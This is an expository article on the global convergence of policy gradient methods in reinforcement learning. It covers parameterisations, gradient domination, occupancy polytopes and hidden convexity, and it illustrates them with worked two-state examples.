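# Global convergence of policy gradient methods with parameterised policies

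## Policy gradient methods and what global convergence means

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy gradient method works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the expected reward, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The classic version, REINFORCE, goes back to Ronald Williams's work around 1990. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE is still the basis of PPO and GRPO, two algorithms for training language models on reward feedback.

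This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because expected reward is generally not a concave function of the parameters. Gradient ascent can stop at a suboptimal local maximum, or spend an impractically long time in regions where the gradient is close to zero. A method converges globally if the value of its policy approaches the best attainable value, even if it is slow to get there.

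### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ (between 0 and 1 here), and a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

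*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) includes a two-state problem small enough to work through by hand. From either the left or the right state, the agent chooses which of the two to be in at the next step. With the paper's costs converted to rewards between 0 and 1, the reward is ½ for staying left, 1 for staying right, and 0 for crossing in either direction. We use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

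The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Always choosing left has value 5 from the left state (a reward of ½ per step, divided by $1-\gamma$) and 4.5 from the right state, where the first move gives no reward. Always choosing right has value 9 from the left state and 10 from the right state, and is optimal whenever $\gamma$ exceeds ½.

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the action value minus the value of the state, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Under the always-left policy, choosing right in the right state has action value $1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 5.05$ and advantage 0.55. Choosing right in the left state has action value 4.05 and advantage −0.95. The optimal policy chooses right in the left state, but the advantage of doing so stays negative until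 the policy has learned to stay right after arriving.

In a finite problem of this sort, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this classical theorem in their textbook draft, *Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that depends on the whole history can do no better than one that depends only on the current state, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. "The best policy" is therefore a clear enough target.

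### From parameters to policies

Policy gradient methods search over stochastic policies that vary smoothly with a parameter vector $\theta$, so that they can take gradients with respect to $\theta$. The rule that turns $\theta$ into a policy is called the parameterisation. Four parameterisations recur in the literature.

| Parameterisation | Rule | Policy class |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \theta_{s,a}$, with the entries for each state non-negative and summing to 1 | Complete |
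| Tabular softmax | $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \propto \exp(\theta_{s,a})$, one free score per state-action pair | Complete |
| Log-linear | $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \propto \exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$, with a given feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ | Usually restricted |
| Neural softmax | $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \propto \exp(f_\theta(s,a))$, with $f_\theta$ a neural network | Usually restricted |

A policy class is complete if it can represent every stochastic policy exactly or arbitrarily closely. The definition allows approximation because the softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it can only approach a deterministic policy as some scores go to infinity. Global convergence must therefore be stated in terms of the policy's value, because the parameters themselves may not converge.

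A restricted policy class leaves out some policies but may still contain an optimal one. In general, the most we can hope for with a restricted class is to do as well as its best member, as Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. "Global" can then mean either the best in the class or the best of all policies.

Two parameterisations can also represent the same policies but behave very differently under gradient ascent. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) replaces the exponential in the softmax with other functions, adds a matching penalty term, and achieves exponentially faster convergence rates than the usual softmax with an entropy penalty.

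### Two identities

Nearly every proof in this subject starts from the same two formulas, and both need a way to count where a policy spends its time. The state visitation distribution does this:

$$d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $p_t(s)$ is the probability that $s_t$ equals $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d^\pi_\mu$ sum to 1 over states, so $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$. Multiplying it by $\pi(a|s)$ gives the occupancy measure, which is the same share for state-action pairs. If the two-state process starts in each state with probability ½, the always-left policy spends 0.95 of its discounted time on the left and 0.05 on the right.

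Write $V^{\pi}(\mu)$ for the value averaged over starting states. The policy gradient theorem is

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big].$$

The left side is the vector of partial derivatives of the value with respect to the parameters. The expectations on the right average over the states the current policy visits and the actions it takes there. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $Q$ is the weight on that direction.

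Surprisingly, the policy gradient formula contains no derivative of the state visitation distribution, even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, drew attention to this because it means a program can estimate the gradient from its own trajectories without knowing the transition rule. The proof starts by differentiating $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)Q(s,a)$ with the product rule, which gives two terms. The first comes from the change in action probabilities at the current state, and the second is $\gamma$ times the expected gradient of value at the next state. Expanding the second term recursively over time produces the visitation weights.

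If the parameterisation itself keeps the probabilities summing to 1, as the softmax does but the direct parameterisation does not, then subtracting from $Q$ any quantity that depends only on the state does not change the gradient. Subtracting $V$ replaces $Q$ with the advantage. For the tabular softmax, the derivative of the value with respect to a single score $\theta_{s,a}$ is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the product of three numbers: the share of time the policy spends in $s$, the probability that it picks $a$ there, and the advantage of picking it.

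This product can be small because the advantage is small, which is what we want, but also because the policy rarely visits $s$ or rarely tries $a$ there. We can't distinguish these three cases by the size of the gradient alone.

The other identity compares two policies that may be far apart. The performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, states that for any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any starting distribution $\rho$,

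$$V^{\pi}(\rho) - V^{\pi'}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

The value of $\pi$ minus the value of $\pi'$ is the discounted total of the advantages that $\pi$'s moves have under $\pi'$. For the two-state problem, let $\pi$ be always-right, $\pi'$ always-left, and start on the left. Always-right spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the left state and 0.9 in the right, so the formula gives $10\times(0.1\times(-0.95) + 0.9\times 0.55) = 4$, which matches the difference between the two policies' values, 9 and 5.

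Put the two side by side and a difficulty shows. The gap to an optimal policy is an average of advantages over the states the *optimal* policy visits. The gradient averages over the states the *current* policy visits. If the current policy seldom goes where the optimal one lives, large advantages there barely register in the gradient. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to train from a spread-out starting distribution $\mu$, even when the distribution of real interest, $\rho$, is something narrower. The price of the remaining discrepancy is the distribution mismatch coefficient,

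$$\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\mu}\right\|_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. With $\rho$ concentrated on the left state and $\mu$ an even split, the coefficient in the example is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. If training also starts only on the left, $\mu$ is zero on the right and the coefficient is infinite. This is a real failure and no artefact of the algebra: the always-left policy never sees the right state, so no small change to it raises its value to first order, even with every stochastic policy available.

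### Stationary points, optima and gradient domination

A stationary point is a parameter setting from which no permitted small change improves the objective to first order. Without constraints, this means the gradient is zero. On the boundary of a permitted region, it means every uphill direction leads outside the region. A local optimum is at least as good as every permitted setting near it, and a global optimum is at least as good as every permitted setting. Every local optimum of a smooth objective is stationary. Minima are also stationary, and so are saddle points, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others.

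Bhandari and Russo's example has three stationary points on one curve. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing right in whichever state it finds itself. From an even starting split, the average value works out to

$$V(\theta) = 13.5\,\theta^2 - 8.75\,\theta + 4.75.$$

This is a parabola that opens upwards. Its lowest point, near $\theta = 0.324$, is stationary, and so are the endpoints $\theta = 1$, the optimal policy, worth 9.5, and $\theta = 0$, the always-left policy, worth 4.75. The slope at $\theta = 0$ is −8.75, so the value increases only towards negative probabilities, which are not allowed. Gradient ascent from $\theta = 0.3$ moves to 0 and stays there, although the class contains an optimal policy.

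Concave functions have no such traps, which makes them easy to maximise. Value is not concave in the parameters, even for complete classes. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO* shows this with a process that gives a reward only if the agent picks the correct action twice in a row. Softmax scores that give each correct action probability ¾ yield 9/16 of the reward on average. The mirror-image scores yield 1/16, and the scores halfway between them yield ¼, whereas a concave function would give at least 5/16 at the midpoint. Some papers describe the problem as minimising a non-convex cost rather than maximising a non-concave reward, but the two are equivalent up to a change of sign.

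Losing concavity does not by itself create bad stationary points, however. In Jamieson's example more probability on either correct action always helps. What the convergence proofs look for is a weaker property that still rules the traps out. An objective $f$ satisfies gradient domination if

$$f(\theta^*) - f(\theta) \;\le\; C\cdot G(\theta)\quad\text{for every permitted }\theta,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a global optimum, $C$ is a constant, and $G(\theta)$ measures how far $\theta$ is from being stationary. At a stationary point $G$ is zero, so the gap to the optimum is zero as well. The choice of $G$ affects speed. If $G$ is the largest first-order gain available inside a bounded region, gradient ascent on a smooth objective closes the gap at least as fast as a constant over $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. If $G$ is the squared length of the gradient (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), the gap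 shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

For the direct parameterisation, Agarwal and colleagues prove an inequality of this form in which $C$ is the mismatch coefficient divided by $1-\gamma$. If the agent has a separate probability for each state, the always-left policy is no longer stationary under an even starting split, because raising the probability of staying in the right state brings a first-order gain of 0.275. The bound on the gap from the left state is then $10\times1.8\times0.275 = 4.95$, and the true gap is 4. Always-left was a trap before because both states shared one parameter, and the left state, with 0.95 of the visits, outweighed the right state, with 0.05.

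### Four questions inside "does it converge?"

Papers with "global convergence" in their titles prove different kinds of results, which are easy to mistake for one another.

Whether bad stationary points exist depends on the landscape, the shape of the objective over parameter space, and not on any particular algorithm. Bhandari and Russo deliberately study only this question, assuming exact gradients and a starting distribution that covers the states that matter.

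Whether the algorithm avoids bad points can depend on where it starts. In the one-parameter example, starting at 0.3 leads to the trap and starting at 0.4 leads to the optimum. Changes to the algorithm can help more with saddle points. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) shows that periodically enlarging the step size gets a policy gradient method past saddle points with high probability, if rewards are all strictly positive or all strictly negative and the parameterisation is regular. "Global" in the title means from any starting point. The method converges only approximately to a local optimum, and even that requires a further assumption about the saddles.

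In 2002, Kakade and Langford asked how fast a method reaches its final policy and deliberately set aside how good that policy is, since a good policy is useless if it takes an astronomical number of steps to reach. Policy gradient methods can be extremely slow even when the objective has no bad stationary points. For softmax policies, the known inequalities resemble gradient domination, but as Huang and colleagues stress, the multiplier depends on the current policy and grows as that policy gives optimal actions less probability. They construct a case with one prompt and a fixed list of responses in which the multiplier becomes exponentially large partway through training, while reward is still rising.

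A policy class may not contain a good policy. If the class excludes values of $\theta$ above ½ in the two-state example, the best remaining policy is always-left. An algorithm that finds this policy has converged globally within the class, but the policy has half the value of the best one outside it.

### The guarantee before 2018

Until 2018 the accepted general result for policy gradient methods was convergence to a stationary point of unknown quality. Sutton and colleagues proved a well-known version. They assume bounded rewards, a policy with bounded second derivatives, a value approximation compatible with the policy's parameterisation, and step sizes that shrink to zero while their sum diverges. In the abstract they claim convergence to a "locally optimal policy", but they prove only that the gradient tends to zero, which is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found the same overstatement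 in several later papers, and argue that local optimality follows only for runs that begin near a local optimum.

A modern statement comes with a rate. Call the objective $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Gradient ascent with step size $1/\beta$ and exact gradients then satisfies

$$\min_{t<T}\big\|\nabla V^{(t)}(\mu)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\beta\,\big(V^*(\mu)-V^{(0)}(\mu)\big)}{T},$$

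where $V^{(t)}$ is the value after $t$ steps and $V^*$ the optimal value. The argument takes two lines. Smoothness ensures that each step raises the value by at least $\|\nabla V\|^2/2\beta$. The total rise cannot exceed $V^*-V^{(0)}$, so the squared gradients have a bounded sum and the smallest of them is at most the average. With gradients estimated from trajectories, an extra term of order $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ appears, $\sigma^2$ being a bound on the variance of the estimate.

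This argument holds for any smooth bounded function, whether or not it comes from a decision process. That generality is useful, but it also means the result can't be improved without further assumptions, because finding the global maximum of a general non-concave function is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the policy is good once training has stopped because, as Jamieson warns, gradients can be exponentially small at terrible policies.

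A proof of global optimality therefore has to use structure specific to the problem. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) did this for the classical problem of controlling a linear system with a quadratic cost, showing that gradient descent reaches the optimum even though the objective is non-convex. It also gave a faster rate for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step by how much it changes the policy. Results for finite decision processes followed within two years. The main convergence theorem in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026), where the learner has to match distributions, still gives only the older guarantee of convergence to a stationary point, which the paper calls the best one can hope for.

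### What different kinds of evidence can show

The parabola counterexample shows that gradient ascent can get trapped at a suboptimal policy even when the policy class contains an optimal one, but it doesn't show how often this happens in problems people care about. Positive results about the optimization landscape apply to every problem that meets their conditions, though they don't establish how fast gradient ascent converges.

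A convergence proof also covers a particular algorithm and often gives a rate. Its assumptions matter as much as its conclusion, especially exact gradients, a starting distribution that reaches every state, and a complete class, because training runs on large problems typically satisfy none of these three. The rate is an upper bound on the time needed, so a slow rate may reflect a loose proof rather than a slow algorithm. Only a lower bound can show that the algorithm itself is slow, by giving a problem on which it provably takes at least that long. Lower bounds describe worst cases and apply only to the method analysed. The lower bound in Huang and colleagues covers plain gradient ascent from a fixed starting policy, with or without a penalty for moving away from that policy. They also prove that periodically resetting the penalty's reference policy avoids the slow convergence.

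Experiments show what happened in particular runs, including the effects of approximations that proofs leave out. On a small problem, the experimenter can compute the optimal value and measure how far the learned policy falls short of it, but with a language model nobody knows the optimal value. A flat reward curve could then mean a global optimum, a bad stationary point or a long plateau.

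## Why the problem is convex in visitation distributions but not in policy parameters

Expected reward depends on a policy's parameters in a complicated way, but on the policy's visits in a very simple one. Count how often the policy takes each action in each state, multiply by the reward for doing so, and add up:

$$\lambda^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid s_0\sim\mu,\ \pi),\qquad V^\pi(\mu)=\sum_{s,a}\lambda^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

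Here $\lambda^\pi$ is the occupancy measure without the factor $1-\gamma$, so its entries are expected discounted visits and sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value is linear in $\lambda^\pi$, so any difficulty must come from which occupancy measures are possible or from how the parameters determine them.

### The occupancy polytope

A vector $\lambda$ of visits has to balance. The visits to a state must equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

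$$\sum_a\lambda(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\lambda(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and every $\lambda$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. We obtain this policy by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to its state, $\pi_\lambda(a|s)=\lambda(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')$. The state totals of $\lambda$ solve the same linear equations as the state visits of $\pi_\lambda$. Those equations have only one solution because $\gamma<1$, so $\lambda$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_\lambda$. As Belomestny and colleagues note, the correspondence is one-to-one on the states that the process can reach from its starting distribution. In a state with no visits, the formula gives 0/0, and the policy can choose any action.

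The linear equations and inequalities that visitation distributions satisfy define a polytope, a flat-sided convex body. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this polytope as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' visitation distributions, with dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over this polytope, which is a linear program. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal, which is a classical theorem.

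Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the size of their description. Policy gradient methods take an approach that looks harder because the linear program requires the transition rule, which the learner usually doesn't know, and one variable for every state-action pair, which is too many for large problems. Here the linear program is useful for proofs, because it shows that the problem has a convex form even if that form is never written out.

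Convexity can also be understood in terms of behaviour. If an agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and follows one policy forever on heads and another on tails, its expected visits are the average of the two policies' visits. This agent has to remember the result of the toss, but the division formula gives a memoryless policy with exactly the same expected visits.

### Two maps that bend

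The parameters determine the action probabilities, which determine the visitation distribution, which determines the value. The value is linear in the visitation distribution, but either of the first two steps can make the value non-concave in the parameters.

A bandit problem, which has a single state and no dynamics, isolates the step from parameters to policy. Let one action pay 1 and the other 0, and let $\theta$ be the softmax score of the first minus the score of the second. The discount plays no part if each episode lasts one step, so the value is just the probability of the better action:

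$$V(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, bends upwards for $\theta<0$ and downwards for $\theta>0$, so it is not concave. But its slope, $V(1-V)$, is positive everywhere, so it has no stationary points, and gradient ascent moves towards the optimal value of 1 from any start. The curve is nearly flat when $\theta$ is very negative (at $\theta=-10$ the slope is about 0.00005), so ascent from there starts slowly but doesn't stop.

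The map from policy to visitation distribution is nonlinear for another reason. To reach a distant state, a policy must take several suitable actions in succession, and the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. In Jamieson's example, which requires two correct actions in a row, the value is $x^2$ if both probabilities equal $x$. This function is convex, whereas maximisation calls for a concave one, even though the parameters here are the probabilities themselves. The nonlinearity is harmless in that example, but not in Bhandari and Russo's two-state example.

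### The two-state trap in full

In the original version of the example, the goal is to minimise cost. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs 0, and crossing in either direction costs 2. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.8 and starts on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. Each policy's discounted visits therefore sum to 5, and the four deterministic policies have the following occupancy measures.

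| Policy | Left state, go left | Left state, go right | Right state, go left | Right state, go right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Stay put | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Always cross | 0 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0 | 10 |

With two states and two actions the polytope has dimension 2, so it is a quadrilateral with these four corners. Two coordinates locate any point in it. Let $x$ be the visits on which the agent goes right from the left state and $y$ the visits on which it goes right from the right state. The balance equations fix the other two entries, and the cost becomes

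$$5.4+1.8x-1.2y.$$

This is a tilted plane over a quadrilateral, lowest at the corner $(0.6,\,4.4)$, always-right. Nothing could be easier to minimise.

Now bring back the one-parameter class, with $t$ for the probability of going right in both states. After the first step the agent is on the right with probability $t$, wherever it was before. It therefore makes $0.6+4(1-t)=4.6-4t$ discounted visits to the left state and $0.4+4t$ to the right state. A visit to the left costs $(1-t)+2t=1+t$ on average, and a visit to the right costs $2(1-t)$. The total is

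$$C(t)=(4.6-4t)(1+t)+(0.4+4t)\cdot 2(1-t)=5.4+7.8t-12t^2.$$

The curve rises from 5.4 at $t=0$ to about 6.67 at $t=0.325$, then falls to 1.2 at $t=1$. Gradient descent from any $t$ below 0.325 decreases $t$ to 0, the always-left policy, with a cost of 5.4, even though the class contains the optimal policy, with a cost of 1.2. Policies in the class have a lower cost than always-left only when $t$ is above 0.65.

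The slope of 7.8 at $t=0$ is a sum over the two states. Suppose the agent goes right once and then reverts to always-left. From the left state, it incurs a cost of 2 to cross, 2 to come back, and then 1 per step, for a discounted total of 6.8, compared with 5 for staying. From the right state, delaying its return lowers the total from 6 to 4.8. Weighting these differences by visits gives a slope of $4.6\times1.8-0.4\times1.2=7.8$, so the left state again outweighs the right.

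DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic because it captures the effect of only one departure at a time. Near $t=0$, a trajectory with $m$ moves to the right has probability of order $t^m$, so only trajectories with at most one such move affect the slope. The benefit of crossing and then remaining on the right requires at least two such moves. (Their remedy, a gradient that holds a sampled policy fixed for $k$ steps, belongs with the other results on restricted classes.) The diagnosis is right about this class, but the gradient is equally myopic for classes where it works well.

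Take the straight line in the quadrilateral between always-left and always-right. The cost falls steadily along it. Its midpoint has visits of 2.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 2.2, in the order of the table, and a cost of 3.3, halfway between 5.4 and 1.2. By the division formula, the midpoint needs a probability of going right of $0.3/2.6\approx0.12$ in the left state and $2.2/2.4\approx0.92$ in the right state. The one-parameter class doesn't contain that policy. Its own halfway policy, $t=0.5$, has a cost of 6.3. Tossing one coin at the start and sticking to the result has an average cost of 3.3. The $t=0.5$ policy tosses a new coin at every step, which nearly doubles the cost because the agent keeps incurring the cost of crossing.

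So the class traces a curve through the polytope between the two ends of the straight line. The curve leaves always-left in the direction $(4.6,\,0.4)$, almost straight towards the always-cross corner and therefore uphill, and later bends towards always-right. The class is convex as a set of *policies*, since averaging the action probabilities of two members gives another member, so the bend comes only from mapping policies to visits.

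### A separate probability for each state

Give the agent two parameters, $p$ for the probability of going right from the left state and $q$ for the probability of going right from the right state. At always-left the slope of the cost is 8.28 in $p$ and −0.48 in $q$. Descent can't lower $p$, which is already 0, but it can raise $q$. While $p$ stays at 0 the cost is

$$3+\frac{2.4\,(1-q)}{1-0.8q},$$

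which falls from 5.4 at $q=0$ to 3 at $q=1$, the stay-put policy.

Crossing from the left becomes the better choice before $q$ gets that far. The cost of staying left forever is 5. The cost of crossing is 2 plus 0.8 times the cost from the right state, so crossing is better once the cost from the right state falls below 3.75, which happens when $q$ passes 0.75. From then on the slope in $p$ is also negative, and descent carries both probabilities to 1. There is no other trap, because the threshold is 0.75 for every $p$ and going right in the right state is an improvement at every setting of the two parameters.

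The two-parameter objective is still not convex, because along the diagonal $p=q$ it equals the parabola $C(t)$, which has a hump. The hump remains in a complete class, but the objective can now be decreased by moving off the diagonal. Bhandari and Russo trace the difference to closure under policy improvement. The one-parameter class is not closed because the greedy improvement of always-left is stay-put, which needs two different probabilities.

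### The hidden convexity theorem

What happened in the two-parameter case is an instance of a general result. A problem has hidden convexity if a change of variables makes it convex, even though the algorithm works in the original variables and never performs the change. For policies the new variables are the visits. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, proved that every stationary point is then globally optimal. They assume that

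- the map from parameters $\theta$ to occupancy measures $\lambda(\theta)$ is one-to-one, and both the set of permitted parameters and the set of occupancy measures it produces are closed and convex;
- the derivative of this map changes at a bounded rate;
- the inverse map is Lipschitz, which means that two occupancy measures a distance $d$ apart come from parameters at most $\ell d$ apart, for some constant $\ell$.

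Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, give a simpler proof, which manages without the second assumption, and two inequalities that make the mechanism plain. Let $R(\theta)$ be the objective, $\theta^*$ an optimal setting and $\theta$ any other. Draw the straight line from $\lambda(\theta)$ to $\lambda(\theta^*)$ and go a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some permitted $\theta_\alpha$ produces this intermediate point. Because the objective is linear (or at least concave) in the visits, the move closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

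$$R(\theta_\alpha)-R(\theta)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(R(\theta^*)-R(\theta)\big).$$

And because the inverse is Lipschitz, the parameters haven't moved far:

$$\|\theta_\alpha-\theta\|\ \le\ \alpha\,\ell D,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the set of occupancy measures. Divide the gain by the distance and let $\alpha$ shrink. Some permitted direction at $\theta$ must have an upward slope of at least $(R(\theta^*)-R(\theta))/\ell D$. If no such direction exists, the gap is zero. This is gradient domination with constant $C=\ell D$, obtained without any mention of action values or advantages.

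The two-state example follows the proof. One hundredth of the way along the straight line in visitation distributions from always-left to always-right, $p$ is about 0.001 and $q$ is 0.1, and the cost has dropped by a hundredth of 4.2, to 5.358. In parameters, this line is a path that raises $q$ first and $p$ later, as gradient descent did. For the one-parameter class, the map from $t$ to visitation distributions is also one-to-one with a Lipschitz inverse, but its image is a curve that is not convex, so the proof's convexity assumption fails.

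An invertible map is not enough either. Fatkhullin and colleagues give the example of minimising $-x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Substituting $u=x^2$, which is one-to-one on this range, makes the objective $-u$, which is linear. But the derivative with respect to $x$ is zero at $x=0$, the worst point, so gradient descent started there never moves. The inverse, $\sqrt{u}$, is infinitely steep at that point, so no finite $\ell$ exists. The theorem applies again if we restrict $x$ to the range from $\delta$ to 1, for any positive $\delta$.

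For the direct parameterisation, Zhang and colleagues show that the assumptions hold if the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. This is because the division formula recovers an action probability by dividing by the visits to the state, which never fall below $\mu(s)$. A small $\mu(s)$ makes $\ell$ large. If $\mu(s)$ is zero for some state, some policies may never visit it. Their behaviour there then does not affect $\lambda$, so the map is no longer one-to-one. The same breakdown occurs in the earlier example where always-left fails when training starts only on the left and the distribution mismatch coefficient is infinite.

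The theorem also comes with a rate. If the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz and the step size is $1/L$, projected gradient ascent satisfies

$$R(\theta^*)-R(\theta^{k})\ \le\ \frac{4L\,\ell^2D^2}{k+1}$$

after $k$ steps. For the direct parameterisation the bound contains the square of the mismatch coefficient. It improved on the $1/\sqrt{k}$ that Agarwal and colleagues had proved for the same method, and the improvement comes entirely from working along straight lines in the space of visits.

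Hidden convexity rules out bad stationary points, but a descent method may still have to follow a long, winding valley to the minimum, so the constants in a $1/k$ rate can be very large. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a family of hidden-convex functions, each with a single minimum, on which any descent method from a certain starting point needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension to reduce the objective by 75%.

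### Invertible nearby, and the trouble with "over-parameterisation"

Requiring the map to be one-to-one over the whole parameter space is a strong assumption, so later papers require it only locally. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in full. Each $\theta$ must have a neighbourhood on which the map to occupancy measures is one-to-one onto a neighbourhood of $\lambda(\theta)$. The local inverses must share one Lipschitz constant. Each neighbourhood of $\lambda(\theta)$ must also contain an initial segment of the line from $\lambda(\theta)$ to the optimal occupancy measure, covering at least a fixed positive fraction of the line that is the same for every $\theta$. This local condition suffices because the proof above uses only small values of $\alpha$.

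The literature calls the condition over-parameterisation. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) combined it with gradients estimated from trajectories. The condition is meant to ensure that the policy is flexible enough to shift its visits in any feasible direction. Taken literally, though, it excludes spare parameters, because with more parameters than the polytope has dimensions, different settings give the same policy and the map can't be one-to-one. The tabular softmax already fails the condition, since adding the same constant to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The argument requires only the weaker condition that, for each short move along the line, some short change in the parameters produces it.

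Even that fails for the softmax over an unlimited range of scores. In the bandit, fixing one score at 0 makes the map from $\theta$ to the probability one-to-one. At $\theta=-10$, changing the probability by 0.00001 requires changing the score by about 0.2, and the ratio of score change to probability change grows without limit as $\theta$ falls, so no single $\ell$ works for every $\theta$. The bandit has no bad stationary points, so the theorem's conclusion still holds, but its assumption and rate do not. Proofs for the softmax need another way to keep the probabilities of good actions away from zero.

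Barakat and colleagues say that the condition holds for tabular policies and is "delicate to relax" beyond them. Neural policies need different arguments, because there is generally no reason to expect the condition to hold for a large restricted class, and it is hard to check because it involves the unknown occupancy measures.

### Objectives that are concave in the visits

The proof used linearity only to show that going a fraction $\alpha$ along the line closes at least that fraction of the gap. Concavity is enough for this. The theorem therefore covers any objective $F(\lambda)$ that is concave in the occupancy measure, which researchers call a general utility. Zhang and colleagues give several examples:

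- exploration without rewards, where $F$ is the entropy of the state visitation distribution and is largest when the agent spreads its time evenly;
- imitation, where the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a convex measure of mismatch, between its own visitation distribution and a demonstrator's;
- safety constraints, where $F$ is expected reward minus a convex penalty for exceeding a budget of expected cost.

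These objectives assign no fixed reward to each step, so there is no value function, and dynamic programming, which works backwards from future values, does not apply. Gradient methods still work because, by the chain rule, the gradient of $F(\lambda(\theta))$ equals the ordinary policy gradient for the reward $r(s,a)=\partial F/\partial\lambda(s,a)$, evaluated at the current visitation distribution. For the entropy objective, this reward is, up to constants, minus the logarithm of the share of time spent in the state, so it is highest in the states the agent visits least. The reward changes with the policy, and the algorithm has to estimate the visitation distribution to compute it.

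A concave objective can have its maximum inside the polytope, and then no deterministic policy is optimal. In the two-state process, entropy is highest when the agent makes 2.5 visits to each state. None of the four corners achieves this (always-cross comes closest, with 2.56 and 2.44), but the one-parameter policy with $t=0.525$ does. The number of visits to the left state is $4.6-4t$, which is linear in $t$, so the entropy is concave in $t$ and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. With cost as the objective, gradient methods can get stuck at bad stationary points in this same policy class. Whether such points exist depends on both the class and the objective, so a paper's claim that a class is benign may not hold for other objectives.

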